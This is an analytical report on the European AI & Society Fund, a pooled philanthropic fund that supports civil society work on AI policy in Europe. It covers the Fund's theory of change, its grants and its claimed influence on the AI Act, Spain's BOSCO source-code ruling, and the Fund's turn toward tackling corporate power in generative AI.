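# European AI &amp; Society Fund: theory of change, priorities and strategic shifts

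## What the Fund is and how it expects to change AI policy

The European AI & Society Fund is a pooled fund. Several foundations contribute money and govern the fund jointly, and a single team makes the grants. The Fund pays civil society organisations in Europe to influence how Europe regulates artificial intelligence and how companies and public authorities use it. These organisations are non-profits independent of government and business, such as rights groups, trade unions and consumer associations. Nearly everything known about the Fund comes from the Fund itself, its host or its funders, which matters most for claims about what the grants have achieved.

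### Origin, host and money

The idea dates from 2019, when a group of funders met at Mozilla's Berlin office. According to Mozilla's *Launching the European AI Fund*, they discussed how they could together "help shape the direction of AI in Europe". Seven of them founded the Fund, then called the European AI Fund: the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, the King Baudouin Foundation, Luminate, Mozilla, the Oak Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Stiftung Mercator. Philea (2020), an association of European foundations, published the launch notice on 24 September 2020. By then, Alliance magazine reported, the Fund's host thought the pandemic had made the project "more urgent".

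The first call offered €1 million to groups that already worked on AI or automated decision-making and to groups that did not, but whose field AI was starting to change. Sixteen organisations won grants. The King Baudouin Foundation lists European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch, both established digital rights groups, alongside the European Patients' Forum, Friends of the Earth Europe and a committee for sex workers' rights. The Fund has kept this mix. More than half the groups it supported in 2025 were social and environmental justice organisations, according to its *Annual report 2025*.

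The Fund added "& Society" to its name in 2023. In its strategy for 2023-25, the European AI & Society Fund (2022) had admitted that people "can't immediately grasp who we are and what we do".

The Network of European Foundations, an association for joint philanthropy, hosts the European AI & Society Fund and, according to the Fund's *About us* page, provides its legal, financial and administrative support. The Fund tells prospective members that each partner foundation sits on a Steering Committee, which helps set the strategy, and can join the working groups that select grantees. Luminate and Stiftung Mercator co-chair the committee. In the Fund's *Strategy 2023-2025* (2024), a mid-term update, the staff wrote that they put grantees "in the driving seat" and try to offset the imbalance of power between funders and grant seekers. The foundations still hold the formal power because they make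 up the committee.

Eighteen foundations were contributing to the Fund by March 2026, according to the Network of European Foundations' *State of Play* (2026). They include large American institutions (Ford, MacArthur, Hewlett, Open Society), European ones such as the Robert Bosch Foundation and Fondation de France, and the Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij, which joined recently. The budget for 2026 is €3.5 million, down from the €4.5 million reported for 2025 in *State of Play* (2025).

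The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries since 2020, according to its host and the current version of its *About Us* text. An earlier version gave a higher total of over €14.5 million for 70 organisations and 14 fellows, who were individual researchers the Fund paid to study market power. The newer total may be lower because it covers only organisations, but it could equally be a correction. The Fund does not explain the drop in either version.

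In March 2026 the host said partners had contributed over €10.5 million since 2020. That figure is probably out of date, because the host had used it four months earlier and the Fund had given away more than that by March. The Fund counts 20 foundations as partners over its lifetime, which fits the 18 current members plus two that left, Bertelsmann Stiftung and the Isocrates Foundation. But the King Baudouin Foundation's *European AI (Fund)* page names another early supporter, Fondation Nicolas Puech, which is on neither of the Fund's lists.

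### A counterweight to companies and governments

The Fund's work centres on the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a benefit, and for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and member states reached a deal on the text in December 2023, so the Fund's first grantees were working during almost all of the negotiations.

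The Fund's founders expected Europe to write the most important rules on AI. Their early thinking drew on *Towards a European AI & Society Ecosystem*, a 2020 study by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. The study argued that only Europe could credibly pursue AI regulation rooted in democratic values, and that the size of the EU market could give such rules influence elsewhere. But industry drove most of the debate because it had most of the resources and technical research capacity, and officials consulted civil society too little.

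This leads to the idea of a counterweight. Catherine Miller used a similar term in *Meeting the AI challenge in 2024*, writing that civil society should be "a counterpower to industry and challenge government overreach". Miller now directs the Fund jointly with Evelyne Paradis, a former head of the LGBTI organisation ILGA-Europe. A counterweight in this sense is a lasting group of organisations that depend on neither companies nor governments and together have enough skill to contest both, in public arguments, over draft laws and over how authorities apply existing laws. The definition includes the state because the concern extends beyond technology giants. One of Miller's examples was Algorithm Audit's analysis of how Rotterdam used profiling to select people for welfare re-examination.

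The Fund leaves policy recommendations to its grantees and counts it as a success when policymakers adopt them. A lobbying campaign, by contrast, promotes a specific text and can close down after the vote. The Fund's approach also differs from paying for research. The Berlin study listed research as one of ten functions that civil society must be able to perform; others included policy expertise, technical expertise, watchdog work, campaigning and litigation. In the European AI Fund's 2021 stocktaking report, *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?*, interviewees valued research mainly when it had a practical purpose, such as mapping where AI was in use or showing that a system did not work.

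The Fund now also runs programmes with a defined target, such as the implementation of the AI Act. Choosing these targets brings it closer to choosing policy than it was at the start.

According to the 2021 report, the first two funding rounds had strengthened six of the ten functions, but not investigation or strategic litigation (court cases that groups bring to set a precedent), the two that interviewees most often called a priority. The report added four functions to the list: community organising, agenda setting, "building alternative futures" and building bridges between people in fields that rarely talk to each other. Building a counterweight this way is expensive. It takes many organisations with different skills, and they need funding for years because lobbying and legislation take longer than most grants last.

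### The steps from a grant to a result

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities should lead to the results it wants. The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategy 2026-2030* organises its theory of change around three objectives: a stronger public interest community (the Fund's name for the technology and social justice groups it supports), more funding for the field, and a more strategic approach shared by funders and grantees.

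Foundations first pool their money. This gives small foundations without an AI specialist access to people who know the field, and lets larger ones spread their risk. The 2021 report added that pooling should reduce duplicated work and let funders back riskier ideas than they would alone.

The Fund then uses the money to make two kinds of grant. Its Build grants are core funding, which an organisation may spend on its general work. The Centre for Democracy & Technology's European office, for example, has €120,000 over two years to continue its advocacy on AI regulation, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database*. The other grants pay for projects on a theme the Fund has picked. The argument for core funding is that a group whose grant ties it to one project cannot easily drop that project when the Commission changes course, as it did in 2025 when it set out to "simplify"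 its technology laws. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*, the Fund commissioned an independent legal academic to identify which provisions grantees should defend. The Fund intends this kind of help, along with training, meetings and €10,000 grants for joint action, to make the groups more effective together than apart.

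The groups use money, skills and contacts to shape public debate, set the policy agenda and secure accountability, which means using the law against those who misuse AI. For example, Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, credits the Fund with helping it take a case about a government algorithm to the Supreme Court, where it won.

The first route is the most indirect. In 2026 the European AI & Society Fund opened a *Call for proposals* for a €2 million programme on "narrative power", in which organisations are to develop new ways of talking about data centres, jobs and young people's lives. This is meant to move people "from opinion to action", and the resulting political pressure is meant to influence decision-makers. Any of these steps can fail, which may be why the Fund is asking applicants to test their strategies as well as develop them.

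The Fund's theory of change ends with AI that "serves people, society and planet". The other two objectives support this goal by bringing in new funders to replace those that leave and by giving the groups a joint strategy so that they coordinate their work. In mid-2026 the Network of European Foundations reported that the Fund was still exploring how to put the strategy into practice but had settled on two opportunities: helping its accountability grantees adapt to a changed political climate, and countering the industry's dominance of the public narrative about AI.

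How would anyone know that the theory works? The 2022 strategy set three tests for the grants:

- grantees report better capacity for policy and advocacy work;
- grantees become more visible, in the media, in meetings with policymakers and in what policymakers cite;
- policymakers adopt their recommendations.

The 2024 update kept almost the same tests for its Build grants. The first relies on reports from organisations that hope for another grant, and the second counts activity. Only the third concerns policy, and it does not show whether the recommendation would have succeeded anyway. None of them measures the last step, the effect of AI on people's lives. That omission is forgivable in a funder of this size, since such effects are slow and hard to measure, but it leaves the last step supported only by argument.

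### Does the money build lasting capacity?

The European AI & Society Fund clearly builds some capacity. The European Disability Forum used its grant to employ a full-time AI policy officer, and told the Fund that it had previously relied on digital rights organisations for guidance. Algorithm Audit says in the Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* that it hired more full-time staff and went on to lead work on a Dutch technical standard. Both accounts come from grateful recipients, but claims about new posts would be hard to invent because they are easy to verify.

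A post funded by a grant may not last beyond it. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) reports the results of a confidential survey of its grantees in February 2023. Many said that without follow-on funding they would have to cut their AI work heavily or stop it. Groups from established fields such as health or migration were financially steadier, but that did not guarantee they would keep working on AI. Some grantees could offer their staff only short contracts. The survey was voluntary and let people answer in any format, so it yields no reliable percentages for most of these findings. However, grantees are normally reluctant to tell a funder about their weaknesses, which makes their answers somewhat more credible.

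The survey also found that two-thirds of the grantees received money directly from at least one of the Fund's partner foundations. They relied heavily on three of these, the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate, above all for core funding. This weakens one advantage of pooling, which is that a grantee still has the other funders' support when one leaves. If the departing foundation also funds the grantee directly, the grantee loses that funding at the same time as the pool shrinks.

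The Fund has faced a real risk of losing a partner foundation. In October 2022 it expected every partner to renew except Luminate, which was undergoing a "strategic pivot". Luminate stayed, later gave $1 million and now co-chairs the committee, but it could as easily have left. Several grantees told the Fund they were worried about strategy reviews at some of the partner foundations.

The independence of the Fund and its grantees also has limits. Only one grantee in the survey reported taking corporate donations, which supports the claim to be independent of industry. But most were trying to raise money from other sources, which included EU programmes and national governments, and governments are among the powers they are supposed to check. The same document also places Luminate, one of the Fund's own partners, among the foundations that draw on technology wealth.

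In 2022 the Fund planned to build "off-ramps" to other funders and aimed for at least half its grantees to find follow-on funding. The June 2024 mid-term update reported that "several" had received further support from partner foundations, but it no longer listed the 50% target among the measures of success. The Fund has mostly renewed its own grants instead. In 2025 it invited 24 grantees to apply for an extension and chose 14, who share €1.8 million until the end of 2027. That averages about €64,000 a year each, roughly the cost of one professional in Brussels. The other ten must find the money elsewhere or do less. The grants create capacity, but most of it seems to last only while someone keeps funding it, and the Fund has become a long-term funder rather than the initial one it planned to be.

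### Do funded groups change policy?

The Fund's claims here are mostly about the AI Act. The 2022 strategy listed policy wins that grantees had "helped secure": the bans on social scoring and mass biometric surveillance in the Commission's proposal, and amendments that members of the European Parliament had tabled at grantees' suggestion. It also cited a joint letter in which 119 organisations demanded that the Act promote fundamental rights. The Fund's *Impact report*, which draws on grantees' reports from April 2023, added that Parliament had adopted civil society positions on biometric identification, emotion recognition, predictive policing and human rights assessments. After the final deal, Miller wrote that duties to assess the impact on fundamental rights, and procedures for redress, "appear to have been secured".

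The claim about the Commission's proposal is the weakest of these. The first grantees began their funded work in 2021 and the Commission published the proposal that April, so the grants had a few months at most to affect it. European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch long predate the Fund and may well have influenced the text, but with earlier funding. Prominent civil society groups also criticised the proposal at the time for loopholes and for lacking red lines on mass surveillance, according to the Fund's 2021 report.

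The letter is good evidence that a coalition existed, but poor evidence that the Fund's support made a difference. The Fund had supported 24 organisations by October 2022, so at least roughly four in five signatories signed without a grant from it. Its small investment may have drawn in many allies, or the letter may have gone out regardless.

The amendments and the Parliament's positions are better evidence of the grantees' influence, because anyone can compare an amendment's wording with what a grantee proposed. By then the grantees had also done two years of funded work. But a position of the Parliament is a starting point for negotiations with the member states, and the final Act is narrower. Article 5 bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and it lets police use live facial recognition in public places in listed circumstances.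 Article 27 does keep the duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights, for public bodies and certain private users of high-risk systems.

To credit a grant with any of this, one would need to know what the grantee would have done without it, and what legislators would have done without the grantee. Other groups and some politicians wanted the same provisions, and the launch of ChatGPT changed the politics halfway through. The Fund has not published a comparison with what would have happened without its grants, and perhaps nobody could produce a convincing one for a law that so many people shaped. Interviews with the negotiators would help, as would a record of which clauses began as a grantee's draft. The present evidence makes it reasonable to believe that funded groups took part throughout and that some of their wording ended up in the Act. It is plausible but unproven that the Act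 would have been worse without the Fund.

### How much philanthropy will pay

The theory also assumes that more foundations will join, but the Fund's 2023 review warned that the number of interested European foundations might be limited, as seemed to be the case in the United States. American foundations had funded such work for longer and on a larger scale. Their interest jumped around 2017 and again in 2020, with the movement for racial justice, but hardly any new funders appeared after that. If Europe reached a similar limit, the review said, "we may need to reconsider our ecosystem approach to supporting civil society". That approach involves supporting a broad range of organisations for years. With a fixed sum, the Fund would presumably have to support fewer of them or give up some of the functions it thinks a counterweight needs.

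The Fund has not yet reached that limit. It had 14 partners when it wrote the warning and now has 18, which have committed €10 million in an 18-month campaign, according to the Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. But demand for its funding has grown faster. Its 2025 call for projects on AI accountability drew a record 325 proposals, of which it could fund 15.

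## AI harm as a matter of rights and justice

The Fund objects to harm from AI on grounds of both rights and justice, and usually does not separate the two. The rights objection is that a system breaches a protection that a person already has in law. For example, hiring software that marks down women can break discrimination law even if the employer did not intend it to. The justice objection is that harm from AI falls mostly on people who already have little money or power, and that those people should help decide how such systems affect them.

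Both objections often apply at once, because people with little power find it hardest to defend their rights. But either can apply without the other. Suppose a city has an accurate program that looks for fraud among people on benefits, and no such program for people who underpay their taxes. The city may be breaking no law, yet its poorer residents get all the scrutiny and suffer all the program's mistakes. Unlawful face recognition at a railway station breaches the privacy of every passenger, so people can object to it without appealing to inequality.

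The distinction between rights and justice matters in practice because courts enforce rights but can do little about a lawful system, however unequal its effects. A justice claim therefore usually has to win political support first. It is also easier to dispute, since people disagree about which inequalities are unfair.

### Who gets the grants

The European AI & Society Fund mostly supports social and environmental justice groups, though it could give most of its money to lawyers and digital rights groups if it cared only about rights. It attributes this choice to "the pressing need for those most affected by AI to shape its future", and the size of its grants suggests that it means this. In its renewals for 2026-27, it gave €160,000 each to the European Disability Forum and the European Network Against Racism, but €120,000 to European Digital Rights. The European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance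 also got €120,000.

The practical argument for this mix is that these groups know about harms a digital rights lawyer might never hear of. The European Disability Forum told the European AI & Society Fund that many of AI's benefits and harms were "unique to our community". The sex workers' alliance is using its grant partly to research how its members use AI. Trade unions know labour law, which can matter more to a delivery rider than the AI Act. One grantee, Novi Sindikat, mobilised Croatian unions to get platforms to recognise gig workers as employees. Spain's National Court ruled in July 2025 that employers must provide information about workplace algorithms (Bonnet Parejo, 2025), and a union is well placed to ask for it.

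According to the justice argument, migrants should have a say in systems that affect them, even if they have no special knowledge and a Brussels lawyer could draft the same amendment. *Turning the tide on AI* (Miller, 2025) describes the commitment to marginalised communities as essential in a hostile political climate. The Fund has since given €120,000 to a coalition of migrant-led groups that are usually short of money and excluded from decisions.

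An umbrella organisation in Brussels speaks on behalf of people, though, and most of them will never see its position papers. Smaller grants get somewhat closer to the people affected. The European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing the new Ecosystem grantee partners* lists seven projects, chosen from 159 applicants, that receive up to €30,000 each to work on issues such as data workers' rights and anti-Muslim bias in algorithms. But the foundations still choose which groups get a voice, so the Fund only partly meets its own standard.

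### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity, the *bono social*, currently 42.5% or 57.5% according to Qué!'s *Bono social eléctrico* (2026). To find out whether a customer qualifies, the electricity company enters the customer's details into BOSCO, a program belonging to the ministry for the ecological transition. BOSCO reports that the customer meets the requirements, does not meet them, or could not be checked, but it gives no reason when the customer does not meet them.

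None of this needs advanced AI. BOSCO compares personal data with a list of legal conditions, which a clerk could do by hand. The AI Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act may not cover it. BOSCO is harmful because it decides automatically, on a large scale and without explanation. More sophisticated systems can do the same, so the case is relevant to AI even if it could also be described as bad administration.

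The government tightened the rules for the discount after a 2016 court ruling, and existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), from the FSFE, an association that campaigns for free software, reports that about 1.5 million then qualified, down from 2.4 million, although an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) instead gives 1.1 million out of 5.5 million. Neither source shows how many people missed the discount because of the software. Civio also blamed a complicated application process and the lack of information about rejections.

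Some of the errors were real, however. The FSFE reports that BOSCO automatically rejected a retired widow who was entitled to the discount under the regulations, even if her income was over the limit. She had a clear rights claim, and the program gave her no way to learn what had gone wrong.

Civio wanted the program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, to check whether the program followed the law. Most of the dates below come from the Supreme Court's judgment in the case, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025).

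- **2018:** Civio asks the ministry for BOSCO's specification, test results and code. The ministry does not answer, and on 27 November Civio complains to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, Spain's freedom of information authority.
- **18 February 2019:** The Council grants access to the specification and test results but not the code, citing copyright.
- **20 June 2019:** Civio goes to court.
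- **30 December 2021:** A central administrative court rules against Civio.
- **30 April 2024:** The National Court dismisses Civio's appeal.
- **8 July 2025:** The Supreme Court hears the case.
- **11 September 2025:** The Supreme Court rules for Civio.

The legal question was whether the state had to hand over the source code of a program that determines who qualifies for the discount. Spain's 2013 transparency law lets authorities withhold information to protect interests such as intellectual property and public security, but they must weigh those interests against the public interest in disclosure.

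The government argued that it held the copyright in the code and that publishing it would help attackers. A ministry official's report warned that attackers could find unknown flaws, access tax data and even, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. The National Court accepted this. It added that BOSCO was only a tool and that the courts could still review any refusal of the discount, whatever software was used.

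This last argument is good, but the Tribunal Supremo had a better answer. BOSCO in effect makes the decision, and someone who gets no reasons has little to base a complaint on. Errors are therefore hard to detect, and because the program is automatic, it repeats them. The ministry's description of how BOSCO works was not enough, since only the code shows whether the program's instructions match the law. On security, the court found that the state had described the risks too vaguely and that outside scrutiny can also make software safer. It ordered the state to give Civio the code.

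The ruling is narrower than its publicity suggests. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), which introduces an English translation that the Fund paid for, says that any public algorithm affecting people's rights must be transparent. Under the judgment, transparency may "sometimes" require access to the code, and the court reached its result by weighing the interests in this one case. The ruling also does not bind anyone outside Spain. The FSFE notes that a Dutch court refused access to the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates.

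The Fund's share of the credit is hard to determine. Civio's director calls the Fund's support "transformative", but the case began two years before the Fund existed.

### What the ruling has changed so far

BOSCO also shows that the main weakness of case-by-case redress is delay. The judgment came seven years after the software turned people down in 2018, and it pays them nothing. The judgment is mostly useful for finding errors that still affect people and for deterring future secret programs.

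Even that depends on enforcement. Civio reported that the government had still not delivered the code at the end of 2025, and made getting it a goal for 2026. This is not unusual in Spain. Civio has counted 324 transparency rulings that central government failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional and local level.

Lawyers can cite the BOSCO ruling against any Spanish authority that hides an algorithm, but someone has to invoke it against each one. Civio's latest grant from the Fund, €77,000 over two years, is partly for new cases built on the ruling. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) describes a dispute in Galicia, where the regional government uses AI to match unemployed people with jobs. The government and the region's transparency commission refuse to share the model. They cite a loss of "return on investment" and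 unspecified security problems, although the Supreme Court had rejected vague security arguments a year earlier.

*Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a €25,000 grant from the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for litigation on digital rights. Civio will use the money to record which authorities ignore the ruling and take two or three of them to court. The BOSCO ruling is a strong legal victory, but its practical effect will remain modest until one of those cases succeeds.

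Correct software would also leave much of the injustice in place. *El bono social eléctrico*, a September 2026 analysis by CostedeOportunidad, reports that more than half of the households entitled to the discount still do not receive it. BOSCO can only approve people who apply. A lawsuit over its source code will not help people who never hear of the discount or give up on the form, and their rights may not have been breached.

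### Paying groups to use the law

The Fund wants more organisations to do what Civio did. It started with €370,000 for three groups with legal expertise: Foxglove in Britain, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte in Germany and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. It then held two open calls.

The smaller call funded work to implement the AI Act. The European AI & Society Fund's *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* announced 10 grants of up to €60,000, about €400,000 in all, from 61 applications. These grants partly address the objection that redress comes too late, because the grantees try to influence the rules before anyone is harmed. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, for example, received €60,000 to influence the European Commission's template for the fundamental rights assessments that the Act requires. The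 Fund considers the legal duty weak and easy to reduce to box-ticking, so much depends on the template's questions.

The larger call, which drew the record 325 proposals, offered €2 million for AI accountability. Applicants asked for €46 million in all, 23 times as much. The European AI & Society Fund's *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable* describes projects that involve 35 organisations. Two of them show the range:

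- A Spanish group, the Observatorio de Trabajo, Algoritmo y Sociedad, got €132,757 to help informal riders for the delivery platform Glovo claim their rights under Spain's 2021 "Rider Law", and to investigate how Glovo gets around it.
- AI Forensics, which audits the algorithms of large platforms, got €160,000 to test a new power in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 40 lets researchers demand data from the platforms, and AI Forensics will share what it learns with regulators and other groups.

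The accountability projects had until December 2026 to finish, so it is too early to judge them by their results. The Fund has reported a first meeting at which around 20 grantees compared methods, including data requests and litigation. The meeting may help the grantees, but it does not show that their projects have held anyone accountable yet.

### Are the groups ready?

The European AI & Society Fund's *How ready are social and tech justice organisations to test and use* reports that only 44% of the 325 proposals for accountability funding mentioned a legal framework. Most planned softer measures, such as writing ethics frameworks or raising awareness. Groups were confident about spotting abuses by public authorities but less able to explain what was wrong with corporate systems such as generative AI, or how to challenge them. Just 7% of the proposals addressed the market dominance of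 big technology companies. The Fund had also hoped for alliances between different fields, but many partners were similar organisations from similar sectors.

More than half of the applicants named no law, although the European AI & Society Fund had told them that equality, consumer and labour law, together with the new technology laws, gave them tools to challenge harm. The Fund did not know whether this was because the new laws were unfamiliar or because applicants lacked legal and technical skill. Its own call may explain part of the result. Applicants did not have to be technology experts, and 74% of them were social justice organisations, which is the breadth needed if AI harm is a matter of justice. Foxglove and the other specialists already had money from the same programme and perhaps did not apply. Still, the result is a bad sign for a strategy that relies on civil society to enforce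 the rules.

The two halves of the Fund's framing are in some tension, because the people closest to a harm often don't know how to litigate over it. The Fund supports both these people and those who can litigate, and trains them together, which is sensible but slow.

### Harm without an identifiable victim

The widow in the BOSCO case could name the decision that harmed her, but many harms are more diffuse, and a law built around individual victims handles them badly. Data centres have become the largest driver of Ireland's electricity demand, according to the European AI & Society Fund, and much of their growth there is due to AI. Yet no household can show how much of its bill or of the local pollution AI causes.

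Collective action helps with some of this. Under the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, even if they are not a victim. However, the authority only has to take the complaint into account. A 2020 EU directive, which covers the AI Act, lets approved bodies sue on behalf of many consumers. Several grantees plan to use these routes. For example, the European Disability Forum is adding a chapter on the strategic use of complaints to its guide for national disability organisations. Civio never had to show that BOSCO had harmed it, because anyone may ask for public information.

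All of these routes require that someone has broken a rule. A data centre with all its permits may have broken none, in which case adding complainants does not strengthen the complaint. The Fund's project in West Dublin therefore relies on organising residents. The think tank TASC is to use €59,450 to study how data centres affect poor neighbourhoods that are already highly polluted, and to help residents put their own demands to the operators.

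## The move towards generative AI and concentrated corporate power

The Fund wrote its strategy for 2023-25 in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or other content) does not appear in the strategy. A mid-term update followed in June 2024, and in January 2026 the Fund described its work as breaking "the stranglehold of tech corporations".

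### Three versions of the strategy

| | October 2022 | June 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Governments and industry drive AI without enough concern for the people it affects | ChatGPT has deepened corporate power, while public bodies use AI without enough safeguards | A few technology giants have captured the direction of AI |
| Goal | Civil society as an "active and effective participant" in policy | A public interest community that "drives the agenda" | AI that serves "people, society and planet" |
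| Opponent | No single one; the interests of government and industry | A "powerful and unaccountable few" in business and the state | Technology corporations |

The European AI & Society Fund's goal has changed most. In 2022 the fund could call itself successful if more groups took part in policymaking and legislators adopted some of their proposals. It now aims to redirect an entire industry, which is a far larger task, and it is hard to say what would count as success for a fund that spends a few million euros a year.

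Concern about corporate power predates the new strategy. Mozilla listed monopoly among the worst features of the internet when it helped launch the Fund in 2020. In her agenda for 2024, Miller wrote that generative AI was "powered by familiar industry giants" and that Microsoft had gained influence from the leadership crisis at OpenAI. She wanted civil society to prepare for work on antitrust law and new economic models. The Fund used the word "stranglehold" about big technology companies in its agenda for 2025, a year before the new strategy. Its home page in November 2026, *Shaping AI to better serve society*, uses milder language, promising AI that is "safe and fair for everyone".

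The European AI & Society Fund has kept core funding in all three versions. It concluded in 2022 that its grantees needed money they could spend flexibly, and in 2026 it again promised "ongoing, flexible funding" alongside more targeted grants.

The Fund is also still concerned about the state, though this is now clearer from its grants than from its rhetoric. Its published summary of the 2026 strategy does not mention governments, but in January 2026 it granted €160,000 to Foxglove, which challenges both governments that add AI to public services without safeguards and the companies that sell the AI. It also gave The Good Lobby Italy €111,708, partly to investigate opaque relationships between large technology companies and the Italian government.

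### From computing capacity to political power

Vera Franz, a philanthropic adviser, led the creation of the Fund's fellowship on AI and market power. Her account of it, Franz, in *How our AI & Market Power Fellows are fighting back against tech*, supplies most of the argument that links generative AI to corporate power. Together with the strategies, it runs as follows:

1. Generative AI needs computing capacity and capital, which are scarce.
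2. A few firms own much of both.
3. Other companies and governments depend on those firms, which gives the firms influence over markets, policy and public debate.
4. Rules that protect people's rights do not remove that influence.

The European AI & Society Fund's main attempt to find evidence of concentrated corporate power in AI was a fellowship supported by the Open Society Foundations. The call for applications, *Global Fellowship Program on AI & Market Power* (2024), invited research into partnerships and business models across the AI supply chain. In November 2024 the Fund chose eight teams, totalling 14 people, who shared €450,000. The call's stated aim was to sharpen understanding of "market concentration in the AI ecosystem". Because the Fund assumed that this concentration existed, evidence from outside the programme carries more weight.

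#### Scarce computing capacity

One of the fellows, Margarida Silva of the research centre SOMO, examined 12 generative AI start-ups. The European AI & Society Fund's profile page *Margarida Silva* reports that 11 used Nvidia's specialised chips and 10 relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the infrastructure to train and run their models. The sample is small, but the result is lopsided enough to be informative. The page dates the study to July 2023, probably by mistake, since Euronews (2025) covered it as news two years later.

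According to *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), EU policy in 2018 mostly treated powerful computers as tools for scientific research, but by 2026 it treated computing capacity as a basic input to production and its scarcity as a threat to European competitiveness. The 2026 view applies best to companies that train large models or serve millions of users. A hospital that runs a small, openly available model on its own machines needs much less computing capacity.

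#### Who owns it

Franz puts the large technology companies' share of the cloud market at 67%. Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) also attributes most of the European market to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The best independent support for the Fund's argument comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which in 2024 described an "interconnected web" of AI partnerships and investments around the same few firms, as Fortune (2024) reported. The authority warned that these links might let the firms shape markets in their own interests, but it did not find that anyone had broken the law.

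#### Influence over markets

Nine of Silva's 12 start-ups also sold their models through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's platforms. The large firms can therefore earn money from a start-up twice, when it trains its model and when it finds customers. Euronews adds that they often get exclusive rights to distribute a model in return for computing power. Another fellow, David Widder, studies how cloud providers' investments tie young companies to their services. *AI & Market Power*, the Fund's summary of the fellows' findings, argues that this lock-in grows over time, so regulators who wait will find it harder to undo.

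Curry, Haraj Touzani and colleagues disagree in *Why current GenAI market dynamics suggest competition is working*. They recommend that authorities monitor the market but act only on clear evidence of harm, because early intervention could discourage innovation. The lead analysts were due to discuss the paper at a conference of CCIA, a technology industry association. That is a reason to read it carefully, but not to dismiss it.

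The two sides are partly talking about different markets. Developers may compete fiercely to offer the best model while nearly all of them rent from the same three cloud companies. Customers would then have falling prices and plenty of choice, and the cloud companies would get paid whichever developer won. Curry and colleagues also want governments to make capital easier to obtain, which suggests they accept that capital is a barrier.

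#### Influence over governments and debate

The argument is weakest here. Open Future is surely right that European governments and critical services depend on computing capacity that American companies control. Franz adds that the companies have the political power to block regulation and have lobbied hard to unpick the AI Act. But any rich industry can lobby, so this does not show that dependence itself gives the companies leverage. Showing that would require a case in which a government backed down because it feared losing a service, and the Fund's summary of the fellows' findings does not include one. The EU did adopt the AI Act despite the lobbying.

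The Fund supported research by Rootcause on public debate about AI. The Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* reports that industry representatives "monopolise media coverage of AI" and that the usual framings of the subject mostly serve industry and, to a lesser extent, governments. This prominence has not persuaded everyone to share the industry's optimism. In a survey the Fund cites, 57% of the public were worried about how AI would change employment.

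#### What rights rules leave in place

If an employer checks its hiring software for discrimination, as the law requires, and corrects the bias it finds, applicants are better off. But the software still runs on the same cloud, and its developer has no more choice of supplier than before. This part of the argument seems right. In *Making Regulation Work* (2024), Miller accepted that "regulation cannot deliver all the change we want to see".

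The EU still has legal tools to use against market power. The Digital Markets Act exists for that purpose, and competition authorities can examine mergers and partnerships. Two grantees, Foxglove and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, joined a submission to the European Commission on competition in generative AI. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets & Partner Civil Society Organisations Urge EU Regulators to Address* quotes the groups as blaming "decades of underenforcement of competition rules in digital markets".

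Some fellows are working on remedies. Friso Bostoen and Giorgio Monti are developing a proposal for a training data market in which AI companies would have to pay journalists and other creators for work they now take for free. Isha Suri, Shyam Krishnakumar and Titiksha Vashist are studying whether open cloud computing, run as public infrastructure, could become a real alternative to the dominant providers. Other fellows looked at how concentrated corporate power might spread into biology, energy markets and the military. These ideas are at an early stage, and few of the groups the Fund supports could carry them forward, because few applicants for its accountability grants proposed work on market dominance.

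### The 2024 plan and where the money went

The Fund reorganised its grants in June 2024. The Build Initiative extended core funding for 18 existing grantees until the end of 2025, at a cost of €1.89 million, or about €105,000 each. The new Breakthrough Initiative had four programmes with a combined budget of €10 million, which the Fund meant to start one by one as money came in.

| Breakthrough programme | Aim | Proposed budget | Awards the Fund has announced |
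|---|---|---|---|
| Making Regulation Work | Use and enforce European law | €4m | €2.77m |
| New Political Thinking | Develop a positive policy agenda | €3m | €450,000 |
| Establishing Global Governance | Put human rights into global rules on AI | €2m | None |
| Writing New Narratives | Counter the industry's account of AI | €1m | None; a €2m successor opened in July 2026 |

The proposed budgets come from the European AI & Society Fund's mid-term update. The awards come from the Fund's *Four programmes to shape AI* and, for the grants to Foxglove and two other legal groups, its *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society*.

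The Fund had good reason to start with regulation. The AI Act was new, and Miller feared "another paper tiger, like the GDPR", the EU's data protection law, which she believes companies flagrantly breach. Enforcement was urgent, while a new political agenda could perhaps wait. The Fund awarded more than two-thirds of the money it had planned for enforcing rules, but less than a sixth of the money it had planned for thinking about what should come after them.

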